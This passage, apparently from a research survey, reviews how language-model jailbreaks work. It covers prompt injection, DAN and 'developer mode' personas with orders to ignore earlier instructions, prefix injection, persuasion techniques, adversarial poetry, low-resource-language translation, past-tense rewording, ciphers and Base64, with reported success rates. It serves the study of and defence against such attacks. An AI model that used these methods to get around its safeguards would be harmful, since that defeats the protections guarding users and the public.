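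A prompt's appearance can matter when the attacker is not the user. Carlini and colleagues describe an assistant that reads a user's email, including a stranger's message with instructions for the model. They call this "prompt injection" and say it may place stricter limits on the attacker. A jailbreak may also have to get past software that checks prompts before the model sees them. Such a filter may miss a prompt that any reader would find suspicious, so getting past it is a different problem from deceiving a person.

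If any input is allowed and every prompt that leads to harmful text counts as an attack, then asking the model to repeat a harmful passage the user has pasted in also counts. Rando and colleagues point out that this request reveals no meaningful weakness. In small-perturbation research, the norm ball excluded such trivial attacks, but Rando and colleagues see no agreed standard that does the same for jailbreaks.

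### Objections to the argument

The harmful request could serve as the clean input. Its correct answer is known to be a refusal, and Wei and colleagues already use a definition of a jailbreak that compares a modified request P′ with an original P. Optimized suffixes fit this description well. Some certificates for language models also treat the harmful request as the clean input, and they cover any suffix up to a stated length.

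An edit budget large enough for a role-play is also large enough to change the correct response. Suppose the original question has 12 words and the attacker may add, remove or replace up to 200. The attacker can write a 200-word story around the question, but can also replace all 12 words with a request for a cake recipe, which the model should answer. One could require the attacker to leave the question intact and only add words. But a forum moderator might quote the same question and ask whether it breaks the forum's rules, and the model should not refuse. A clean input exists in these cases, but distance from it no longer determines whether the model should refuse.

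Small rewordings challenge the second premise more directly. Putting a question in the past tense may change only two words, and the correct answer often stays the same. A proof that no two-word change could turn a refusal into compliance would cover this attack. The premise therefore holds for many semantic jailbreaks, but not all.

The argument also concerns the results of small-perturbation research, whose methods may still carry over to semantic jailbreaks. Carlini and colleagues tried existing text-search methods on Vicuna, a small model trained to avoid toxic output. They let the attacks change up to 30 tokens and counted a success if the model produced a chosen toxic word. The best method succeeded 8% of the time. Brute-force tests showed that the methods missed attacks known to exist, so the low success rate did not show that the model was robust. The researchers also attacked models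 that accept pictures as well as text, where the old technique of adjusting pixels along the gradient worked easily. They conjectured that better text searches would work too.

Zou and colleagues published such a search a month later. It made Vicuna comply with 99% of harmful requests when it optimized a suffix for each one, although the study used different requests and a different measure of success. So at least one method from image research worked on chatbots after some redesign. But it produced optimized suffixes, so the result doesn't show how well the older methods work on semantic jailbreaks.

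### Two explanations from 2023

Wei and colleagues gave the first systematic account of why jailbreaks work. They tested models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in spring 2023, so the success rates they measured are out of date, but later researchers still use their two explanations.

They call the first one "competing objectives". Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. In prefix injection, the user tells the model to start its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The instruction looks harmless, and training penalizes the model for refusing harmless instructions. After that phrase, a refusal is unlikely, because enthusiastic agreement is rarely followed by a refusal in web text. Refusal suppression is a similar attack in which the user sets style rules that exclude the usual wording of a refusal.

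GCG searches for a suffix that produces the same agreeable opening. A semantic jailbreak and an optimized suffix can thus exploit the same weakness, though only the semantic jailbreak is readable. The search was often more effective than asking for the opening directly. In tests by Zou and colleagues, adding an instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" raised GPT-4's compliance from 8.0% to 13.1%, well below what their suffixes achieved.

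The second explanation, "mismatched generalization", is that a model's skills extend further than its safety training. GPT-4 had learned to follow instructions in Base64, but its safety training probably contained no harmful requests in that form.

Wei and colleagues used these two ideas to design attacks. They tested 30 methods, including a control that sent each request unchanged, on 32 harmful requests and labelled the replies by hand. To check that the details of an attack mattered, they also tested altered versions that should not work. The table gives the share of requests that each model answered.

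| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 3% | 0% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% |
| The same, with "Hello!" as the opening | 6% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% |
| The same, with the rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 for both request and reply | 34% | 38% |
| Base64 for the request only | 9% | 0% |
| A popular role-play from a jailbreak website | 75% | 0% |
| A combination of several methods | 94% | 81% |

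The altered versions did worse, as expected if the explanations are right. But the test used only 32 requests, so 22% and 6% represent seven answers and two, and prefix injection alone did not work on Claude at all. The combined attacks are stronger evidence. The researchers tried the best ones on 317 more requests that they had not looked at while designing the attacks. The combination in the table succeeded on 93% of these with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude.

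Safety training can be narrow. Claude refused every role-play prompt, even when the request inside was harmless, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to refuse role-play. But at least one other method worked for each of the 32 requests.

The more capable GPT-4 resisted the popular role-play better than the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo but was more vulnerable to Base64. The role-play succeeded on 75% of requests with GPT-4, compared with 97% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 could read requests encoded in Base64 and answered 34% of them, while GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them and answered 3%. Wei and colleagues concluded that each new skill a model gains may give attackers another way to exploit it, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that can't read Base64, for example, would miss a harmful request written in it.

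They also doubted that more data or larger models would remove competing objectives. The published training objective for InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, rewards replies that people prefer but penalizes the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text. The conflict is therefore part of what the developer trains the model to optimize. An image classifier trained only to label pictures has no obvious equivalent.

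These explanations remain hypotheses. Wei and colleagues could confirm them only indirectly because they had just black-box access to the models. In 2025, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* still called these explanations a prominent hypothesis and said the specific reasons for the failures were insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* aimed to test mismatched generalization by combining attacks that a model can resist individually, on the theory that safety training did not cover the combination.

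The past-tense attack supports the second explanation but complicates it. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* attributes the failure to a lack of past-tense examples in refusal training, and reports that models can learn to refuse past-tense questions when developers add such examples. But refusal training carries over well to other languages and to some encodings. The number of changed words therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a refusal will hold, since a translation changes every word of a request and a change of tense alters only a few. The researchers suggest that a model represents the same idea similarly in different languages but has to represent past and present differently.

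### Pfau's division

In a short forum post, *A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks*, the researcher Jacob Pfau finds the usual terms unhelpful and instead proposes distinguishing attacks by what they exploit.

Cognition attacks exploit the workings of a particular model. A capable model contains many useful mechanisms, and an attacker with enough freedom over the input can combine them in ways that make the model malfunction. Pfau's examples include GCG suffixes and Base64. Generalization attacks exploit gaps in training, cases where the developer's examples don't determine what the model should do. Pfau imagines a user who asks for dangerous instructions and claims that someone will kill the user if the model doesn't provide them. Training on ordinary questions and answers may not have determined how the model should respond.

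Generalization failures and cognition attacks would need different remedies. Pfau expects generalization to improve steadily with more ordinary training data, but is less sure that this would help against cognition attacks. Rewording or filtering the input should help against many cognition attacks, because it disrupts the odd combination of tokens, but he wouldn't expect it to help when the meaning of the request causes the failure. This is a reason to treat most semantic jailbreaks separately from optimized suffixes, and it doesn't depend on a prompt's length or who wrote it. The distinction doesn't depend on access to the model either, since an attacker may find either kind of failure with or without the weights.

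Pfau offers no experiments, and the boundary is uncertain in cases like Base64. He counts it as a cognition attack, while Wei and colleagues use it as their main example of mismatched generalization. Their results fit their reading better, because the attack worked on the model that could read Base64 and mostly confused the one that couldn't. That looks more like a normal skill that safety training didn't cover than a malfunction. But software that decoded the text first would turn the attack back into a plain request, and Pfau expects that kind of remedy to work against cognition attacks.

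## Role-play, personas and persuasion

Role-play prompts were among the first jailbreaks the public found. Users shared them on Reddit and Discord. One Reddit forum for jailbreaks gained 12,800 members in six months.

### "Do Anything Now"

In the best-known of these prompts, the user tells ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, short for "do anything now", who doesn't have to follow OpenAI's rules. Much of the text restates this point. Some versions also give DAN points and take some away for each refusal. The user then asks DAN the question.

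In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced how such prompts spread. They collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. Users of those platforms had identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. Three people then independently labelled a sample of 400 prompts and almost always agreed.

The collection contains fewer than ten jailbreaks from December 2022. Its first DAN prompt appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other forums about a month later. Most of the writers seem to have been amateurs, since 79% of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks did so only once. But 28 accounts kept revising their prompts for more than 100 days, and the busiest posted 36 prompts over 250 days. To avoid detection, some Discord users asked others not to repost prompts in public.

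The researchers grouped the prompts by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. They linked similar prompts and ran clustering software, which found 131 groups, but only 11 had nine or more prompts. Researchers had also used edit distance to limit how much an attack on a text classifier could change the text. Here it was used to identify copies and revisions of the same text, not to predict whether the text would work.

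DAN and its close variants formed one of the large groups. Another combined a persona with orders to ignore earlier instructions and a claim that ChatGPT was in "developer mode". In other groups, users invented a fictional world, claimed that the conversation was an exception to the usual rules, or added a second character who always contradicted the first.

Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each large group on six models. They combined each prompt with 390 questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI restricted and sent each combination five times, for a test set of 107,250. An attempt succeeded only if the model answered the question, so a general description of the subject didn't count. They also repeated the test on later versions of GPT-3.5:

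| GPT-3.5 version | Question alone | Average jailbreak prompt | Best jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The first column is high because many of the questions were requests for things like legal advice or campaign material, which the model often provided anyway. The prompts made more difference on questions about illegal activity. The March version answered 5.3% of these when users asked directly, 51.7% with the average prompt and all of them with the best one.

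Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest had been online for over 240 days. Most of the prompts tested stopped working on GPT-3.5 between the June and November versions. By November, the model was less likely to answer a question with a typical jailbreak added than the same question asked directly. It even refused to add 1 and 1 when the request was placed inside one of the old prompts. Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard. The safeguard seems to have detected the jailbreak prompts and blocked them regardless of the user's request, much as Claude v1.3 refused harmless requests inside role-plays in Wei and colleagues' tests.

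The jailbreaks people wrote averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of an ordinary shared prompt, but longer prompts were not significantly more successful.

### What a frame changes

A role-play puts a frame around a request, meaning text that affects how the model interprets it. Suppose a film club's chatbot has instructions not to reveal endings, and a user wants to know how a certain film ends. The user could frame the question in several ways:

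| What the frame changes | Harmless example |
|---|---|
| Who is speaking | The chatbot should answer as a critic who loves to discuss final scenes |
| What the answer is for | The user needs the ending for a quiz |
| Which instruction takes priority | The club has lifted its rule for the evening |

Each frame gives the chatbot a reason to reveal the same ending, and that reason conflicts with the instruction to keep the ending secret. This is a mild case of what Wei and colleagues call competing objectives. A DAN prompt combines a new speaker with a claim that the old rules no longer apply.

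*DeflectBench* (2026) measured the effect of framing separately from content by asking four models to write fallacious arguments about 80 claims, using seven frames. The average refusal rate for each claim stayed between 19.3% and 30.3%, but the frame made a much larger difference. For personal attacks on the same named target, the models refused nearly every request under some frames and almost none under one called "coach".

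However, the frame also affected the answers. Under the coach frame, the models labelled between 89% and 99% of the fallacies they wrote. A labelled fallacy is arguably less harmful than one a campaign could publish unedited, so some of the extra compliance may have been reasonable.

### Forty ways to persuade a model

A user can also try to persuade the model without giving it a persona. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, listed 40 persuasion techniques from research on people in fields such as psychology and marketing, including logical appeals, compliments, expert endorsement and threats. They then trained a version of GPT-3.5 to write the prompts by rephrasing plain requests with a chosen technique.

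"How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them" first tested 33,600 persuasive rewrites of 42 requests on GPT-3.5, which had refused all 42 in their original form. Logical appeals and endorsements by an authority were among the most effective techniques, with success rates above 60% on some subjects. Threats were generally much less effective.

In a second test, with 50 requests and up to three trials for each, the method succeeded on 88% of requests to GPT-4, 86% to GPT-3.5 and 68% to a small Llama 2 model. It never succeeded against either of the two Claude models tested. After ten trials, the rates for the GPT and Llama models were between 92% and 94%.

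One trial could use all 40 techniques, so ten trials allowed up to 400 prompts for each request. If each prompt had an independent 0.6% chance of working, 400 prompts would produce at least one success about 91% of the time. The results therefore show that a persistent attacker will probably find a persuasive wording that works, not that a typical persuasive prompt works. Some rewritten requests also asked for less than a plain request would. One about explosives asked only for a "high-level description" of the chemistry.

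### "Call me a jerk"

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled test by a group at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. The group used seven principles of persuasion identified by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author. They asked GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. For each principle they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control prompt of similar length and tone, and they ran 1,000 conversations for each of the 28 combinations of principle, request and prompt type. The model complied in 33.3% of the control conversations and 72.0% of the persuasive ones.

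The insult is harmless, so it is a convenient example for measuring the size of an attack. In the authority test, the user claims that someone has promised the model's help. The control prompt names Jim Smith, "someone who has no knowledge of AI", and the persuasive prompt names Andrew Ng, "a world-famous AI developer". For another principle, Meincke and colleagues used the request alone as the control.

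| Prompt | Words added to the plain request | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| "Call me a jerk" | 0 | 18.8% |
| With Jim Smith's promise | 30 | 31.9% |
| With Andrew Ng's promise | 27 | 72.4% |

The Andrew Ng version is more effective than the Jim Smith version and closer to the plain request, so a budget of 28 words would allow only the Andrew Ng version. Turning the Jim Smith version into the Andrew Ng version takes nine word changes and more than doubles the compliance rate.

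Perplexity doesn't reveal the attack either. Suppose the Andrew Ng prompt has 40 tokens and a language model gives them a typical probability of 1/30, for a perplexity of about 30. If five of those tokens became ten times less probable, the perplexity would rise by a factor of 10^(5/40), or about 1.33, to roughly 40, far below that of a typical GCG string. Zeng and colleagues left perplexity filters out of their tests of defences because their prompts read as ordinary text.

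Small changes in the control prompts also affected compliance. Compliance with the lidocaine question ranged from 0.7% to 99.9% across the seven controls, none of which was meant to be persuasive. Supposedly neutral wording could therefore affect compliance more than persuasion did on average. When the researchers added more insults and drugs, for a total of 70,000 conversations, the average effect of persuasion fell from about 39 percentage points to about 28. A pilot study with the larger GPT-4o gave mixed results, partly because the model nearly always refused some requests and nearly always granted others.

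### Persuading newer models

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. These reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers asked for help making six regulated substances across 126,000 conversations. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

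| Principle | Difference between the two prompts | Control | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The user first gets an answer to an easier, related question | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | The person asking is a sister instead of a stranger | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | Many students are said to look for different approaches | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | The person asking is Marie Curie instead of a stranger | 25% | 35% |
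| Scarcity | The request includes a countdown | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | The user praises the model's explanations | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user copied out some notes by hand instead of photographing them | 24% | 31% |

The change from a stranger to a sister had an especially large effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, raising compliance from 6% to 66% for one steroid, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's own publication.

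Averages like these depend on the choice of substances. The researchers used a pilot to select only substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. This made it easier to detect an effect of persuasion, but the rates don't indicate how models respond to requests they almost always refuse. The ranking of the principles is also unreliable, because it depends on how the researchers worded each one.

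The higher compliance with the Marie Curie prompt need not mean that the model believed she was asking, since she died in 1934 and the prompt described an imagined scene. Meincke and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that models learn social patterns from human text, in which people often defer to experts and return favours. Human raters may then reinforce these patterns by rewarding polite, cooperative replies. The models' reasoning sometimes mentioned the user's flattery, but persuasion still raised compliance overall.

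### Requests in verse

Poetry can change the style of a request without adding a persona or an argument. For *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues wrote 20 poems in English and Italian that each ended with a harmful request. Their harmless sample poem describes a baker with a secret oven and ends by asking how to make a layer cake. They sent each harmful poem once to 25 models from nine developers, and 62% of the replies were unsafe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe replies to all 20 poems, GPT-5 to two and GPT-5 nano to none.

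The researchers then had the model DeepSeek-R1 turn 1,200 prompts from a standard safety benchmark into verse, using five of their poems as examples of style. The table gives the share of unsafe replies for six of the developers and for all 25 models.

| Developer | Prose | Machine-written verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
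| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |
| All 25 models | 8.1% | 43.1% |

The two sets contain different requests, so the gap between 62% and 43% doesn't show that people write better adversarial poems than machines. The hand-written set also has no prose results to compare with, so the comparison between prose and verse in the larger set is better evidence that style matters.

A panel of three language models judged the replies by majority vote. All three were among the 25 models under test, and one, DeepSeek-R1, had written the verse. People checked 600 of about 60,000 replies, and Bisconti and colleagues report strong agreement with the panel. They counted a reply as unsafe if it willingly engaged with a harmful request, even if it contained no useful detail, whereas Souly and colleagues' method would give such a reply a low score. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that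 language models tend to overcount unsafe replies, but they call their rates a probable lower bound. The difference between prose and verse is more reliable than either rate because the same panel judged both, although it may have made more mistakes on replies to poems.

*ASCII Attack* (2026) presented harmful requests to 11 models as artistic critique. Success rates in its two main runs differed by 6.39 percentage points when one judge decided what counted as a success, but by about two points or less when at least two judges had to agree. A majority vote is therefore likely to give more consistent results than a single judge, though the majority can still be wrong.

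Outsiders can't easily check the poetry results. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), a follow-up from the same laboratory, says it will not release the prompts or replies because they are harmful. The original study was also still an unreviewed preprint when *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) discussed it.

It isn't clear which feature of poetry causes the effect. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) tested poetic devices separately and found that no single one was necessary or sufficient. The results suggested that the effect comes from several formatting irregularities combined. In the New York Times article republished by The Spokesman-Review, Bisconti says poetry is just one example and nearly any change of style can get past the safeguards.

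Larger models were often more vulnerable. On the machine-written verse, the unsafe rate was 1.5% for GPT-5 nano, 3.7% for GPT-5 mini and 6.1% for GPT-5. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models may fail to understand the request in a poem, much as GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to read Base64.

### Old personas on recent models

Developers seem to have made the original persona prompts much less effective. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* says that models now learn to refuse many common jailbreaks, including impersonation and persuasion. Bisconti and colleagues wrote in 2025 that newer successful attacks require several turns, automated search or a careful combination of techniques. But these are general remarks, and published tests of the original DAN prompt on current commercial models are hard to find.

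The Wharton experiments offer indirect evidence. Persuasion raised compliance by about 39 percentage points on GPT-4o mini and by 16 on the three newer models, although the two studies used different requests.

Simple claims about the user's role can still get past a model's safeguards. In spring 2026, the security company LayerX found that Claude would attack a computer network if users said they were testing its defences, The Spokesman-Review reports. Anthropic could block such requests, but this might also stop companies from testing their own networks. A developer can refuse the DAN text because few people have a legitimate reason to send it, whereas a claim to be a security tester may be true. Even fictional personas are difficult to block as a class. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreak prompts were close in meaning to ordinary prompts asking ChatGPT to play a game or a character.

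### What perturbation research could have predicted

Perturbation research could have predicted how the November 2023 safeguard would fail, because text classifiers had failed in the same way for years. Shen and colleagues used an existing tool for testing language systems to add random typos to the old jailbreak prompts. With typos in 10% of the words, the success rate of the best prompt rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. This attack fits the small-perturbation model well, since the known jailbreak is the clean input, the share of changed words is the perturbation budget, and the altered text keeps its meaning.

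The older research would have been less help in predicting that a persona would work in the first place. The closest thing to a persona in that research is a change in context or style, such as the sentences that Jia and Liang added to Wikipedia paragraphs or the altered backgrounds behind handwritten digits. Developers could have taken those results as a warning that refusals learned from plain requests might not hold for stories or verse. But they wouldn't have learned from them which stories or styles to worry about.

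Predictions from social science were more specific. Meincke and colleagues expected all seven principles to raise compliance, and all seven did in the 2026 study. In the 2025 study, commitment was consistently the strongest principle across different requests, but the order of the others changed.

Bisconti and colleagues describe the effect of poetry as a "distributional shift", meaning that the input differs from the examples used in training. They infer the size of this shift from the attack's success rate, so the shift can't also explain that rate. Measuring how far each poem is from its prose original wouldn't be enough either, because a distance calculated from the text alone would be the same for every model. Verse raised the share of unsafe replies by 62 percentage points for DeepSeek's models and 3 for Anthropic's, although both received the same 1,200 poems.

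## Encodings, ciphers and less common languages

Role-play surrounds a request with new text. Attackers can also leave the request as it is and write it in another form. The question "How do I bake bread?" has 20 characters, and in Base64 it becomes a string of 28:

SG93IGRvIEkgYmFrZSBicmVhZD8=

The encoded string differs from the original in 19 of the first 20 positions (the "r" in "bread" matches by coincidence) and is eight characters longer. The message is still intact, because a simple program can turn the string back into the question.

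Ciphers work in the same way, and so does translation, although it can lose some of the meaning. The attack needs a form that the model can read but that its safety training did not cover, the situation that Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalization. The chance of a useful harmful answer is then a product:

P(useful answer) = P(reads) × P(complies, if it reads) × P(answers well, if it complies)

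If a model reads a cipher half the time, complies with 60% of what it reads and answers half of those requests well, the attack yields a useful answer 15% of the time. More capable models tend to read ciphers more reliably and give better answers, while safety training is supposed to make them comply less often.

### Less common languages

A language is "low-resource" if little text in it is available for training. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate the 520 AdvBench requests into twelve languages, sent them to GPT-4, translated the replies back and labelled them by hand. The table gives the results for English and six of the languages.

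| Language | Answered | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Italian | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |

GPT-4 refused almost no requests in Hmong, but it often failed to give a sensible reply. Sometimes it just named the language or translated the request back into English. Sometimes it misread a word, for example taking "script" to mean a play instead of a program.

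Later papers, including the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), quote a success rate of 79% from this study. That figure counts a request as answered if it worked in any of the four low-resource languages. At the rates in the table, at least one of four independent attempts would succeed about 84% of the time, so 79% is roughly what to expect from trying each language in turn. The quality of the answers is also in doubt. Souly and colleagues could not reproduce the study's Scots Gaelic result, and Yong and colleagues themselves noticed that a role-play prompt in English produced more detailed answers.

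Translation alone seems much less effective on later models. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested seven commercial models in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful replies to more than 10% of single translated requests in any language (17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili). Only 47 translations passed the researchers' quality check, so those percentages represent about eight and six replies. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were no longer the newest.

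Other work from 2026 suggests that the gap has narrowed but not closed. The same review describes a study of 12 Indian languages in which safety fell steadily with the amount of available text. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested leading open models and found weaknesses that English-only tests had missed. Requests adapted to a local culture exposed failures that direct translations did not.

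These results complicate the past-tense study's suggestion that refusals carry over between languages because models represent the same idea similarly in each. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that prompts in low-resource languages are only weakly connected to the internal patterns that models use for safety in English. Although this evidence is correlational, it fits the table above, in which GPT-4 refused requests as reliably in Italian as in English, but less reliably in Zulu.

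### A change of tense

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, up to 20 times each. GPT-4o answered 1% of the original requests. With GPT-4 as the judge, one rewording raised this to 57%, and up to 20 raised it to 88%. A stricter judge lowered the last figure to 65%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, 20 attempts would almost never all fail, so some requests must have been much harder to get answered than others. The method worked least well on requests for harassment, disinformation and sexual content, perhaps because they contain more obvious warning words.

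The future tense worked less well, with a 61% success rate on GPT-4o. The difference was larger on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the past tense succeeded 53% of the time and the future tense 5%. The researchers suggest that models may treat questions about history as more innocent, or that refusal training may contain more requests about the future. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview still complied with 78% of the requests when they were reworded in the past tense, but its answers tended to be less specific.

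One of the other models, R2D2, is directly relevant to the older research because its developers had trained it against GCG suffixes. Training against this kind of small change did not protect it against past-tense rewording. It answered 23% of the plain requests and 98% after rewording, the highest rate of the eight models in the main comparison.

However, the edits often changed more than the verb. Turning "Write a guide to baking bread" into a question about how people baked bread replaces most of the words. In *PAST2HARM* (2026), a later study of models that handle pictures as well as text, a program that only substituted verbs did substantially worse than a language model that reworded the whole request, so a two-word change may often fail.

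The original researchers also tried to remove the weakness with further training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mix of ordinary conversations and 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal. They then tested it on the other 50 requests and on 100 harmless questions about similar subjects.

| Share of refusals in the training mix | Past-tense attack succeeds | Harmless questions refused |
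|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Examples of the attack were enough to stop it, but the model also began to refuse questions it should have answered. The researchers thought more data could improve this trade-off.

### Ciphers and capable models

An attack that depends on reading a cipher should fail on a model that can't read it. *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) tested this by sending GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 harmful requests on 11 subjects in several ciphers. For requests about crime, people read 50 replies for each cipher and counted those that were natural and relevant. GPT-4 then judged how many of 199 replies were unsafe.

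| Form of the English request | GPT-3.5, readable | GPT-3.5, unsafe | GPT-4, readable | GPT-4, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII (a number for each character) | 48% | 37.2% | 100% | 68.3% |
| Caesar cipher (each letter shifted by three) | 0% | not tested | 94% | 73.4% |
| Morse code | 0% | not tested | 86% | 55.3% |
| Plain English with a similar prompt | 100% | 38.2% | 96% | 70.9% |

With ASCII, GPT-4 gave unsafe replies far more often than GPT-3.5, at 72.1% against 23.7% across all 11 subjects. The gap was smaller on crime. Among readable replies on that subject, about 78% of GPT-3.5's and 68% of GPT-4's were unsafe, so GPT-4's higher rate there came from reading the encoding better, not from a greater tendency to comply. The researchers did not check readability for the other ten subjects.

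Much of the effect in the table came from the prompt surrounding the cipher, which included instructions about using a cipher and sample exchanges with harmful answers. When Yuan and colleagues kept this material but left everything in plain English (last row), GPT-4 gave unsafe replies about as often as it did with real ciphers. When they then replaced the harmful samples with harmless ones, the unsafe rate fell to 1.0% for plain English and 2.0% for ASCII, but only to 25.6% for the Caesar cipher and 39.7% for Morse code. The Caesar and Morse results are better evidence that a cipher itself can weaken refusals.

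A model can read a cipher without complying with the request in it. Claude 2 gave readable replies to 96% of the ASCII requests and unsafe replies to none. Developers can also fix a particular weakness. In Wei and colleagues' tests of an early GPT-4, Base64 worked on about a third of requests when both request and reply were encoded. Yong and colleagues found that it worked on 0.19% of requests to a later version, and suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard.

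New abilities can also create new weaknesses. In 2023, GPT-4 could not use an alphabet that Yuan and colleagues had invented, even with more than ten examples. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2024) reported that newer models could learn invented encodings from examples in the prompt. The models refused as usual when the encoding was too simple and produced nonsense when it was too complex. More capable models could handle more complex encodings, and the researchers found them more vulnerable overall. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) reports that safety training is still less effective when recent models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI communicate in a cipher they have just learned.

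Evidence from other kinds of jailbreak suggests the opposite. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) paired language models as attackers and targets in more than 600 combinations, using attacks that imitate human red teamers. The attacks succeeded far less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. The two findings are compatible because greater capability may protect a model against persuasion while exposing it to encodings. An attacker who argues with a model has to outwit it, but software can apply a cipher without understanding the request, and the target does the difficult part by decoding it.

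### Whether the answers are any good

An encoded request might get past a refusal and still produce a poor answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss with questions whose answers they could check. They made models refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, used jailbreaks to get answers anyway, and compared the accuracy of those answers with that of the original model:

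jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

The jailbreak tax is the share of its accuracy that a model loses under an attack, so a fall from 90% to 45% is a tax of 50%. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model lost more than 40% of its accuracy on the hardest mathematics problems when they were translated. Some attacks reduced accuracy very little, while one in which another language model rewrote the prompt reduced it by up to 92%. Larger Llama models did not generally lose less accuracy than smaller ones.

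In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reached a different conclusion about size. They applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers, to harmless science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, a much more capable model, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. In a sample of transcripts, success at decoding correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.79), and Opus 4.5 could read four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

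The choice of attacks may explain the disagreement. The largest losses that Nikolić and colleagues measured came from attacks in which a model rewrites the prompt. If the rewrite drops or distorts part of a problem, a better target model can't restore it. A cipher preserves the whole question, so a model that decodes better recovers more of it. Zhu and colleagues also reported the best result from ten ways of asking each question, which would tend to reduce the measured loss.

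The study weakens the case for relying on garbled answers as protection, at least for ciphers. It doesn't show that the 28 jailbreaks work on current Claude models, because the researchers measured the quality of answers separately from whether an attack gets past the safeguards, and most of the 28 don't defeat the classifiers Anthropic now uses. They also tested only one company's models.

### Rotated pictures

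A rotated photograph of a dog, like a shifted one, is far from the original in every norm but still shows a dog. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let an attacker rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10% of its size in each direction. Three numbers describe every such attack: the angle θ, the horizontal shift δu and the vertical shift δv. The attacker looks for the values that maximize the loss,

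max over δu, δv, θ of L(T(x; δu, δv, θ), y)

where T is the transformation, x the picture and y its correct label.

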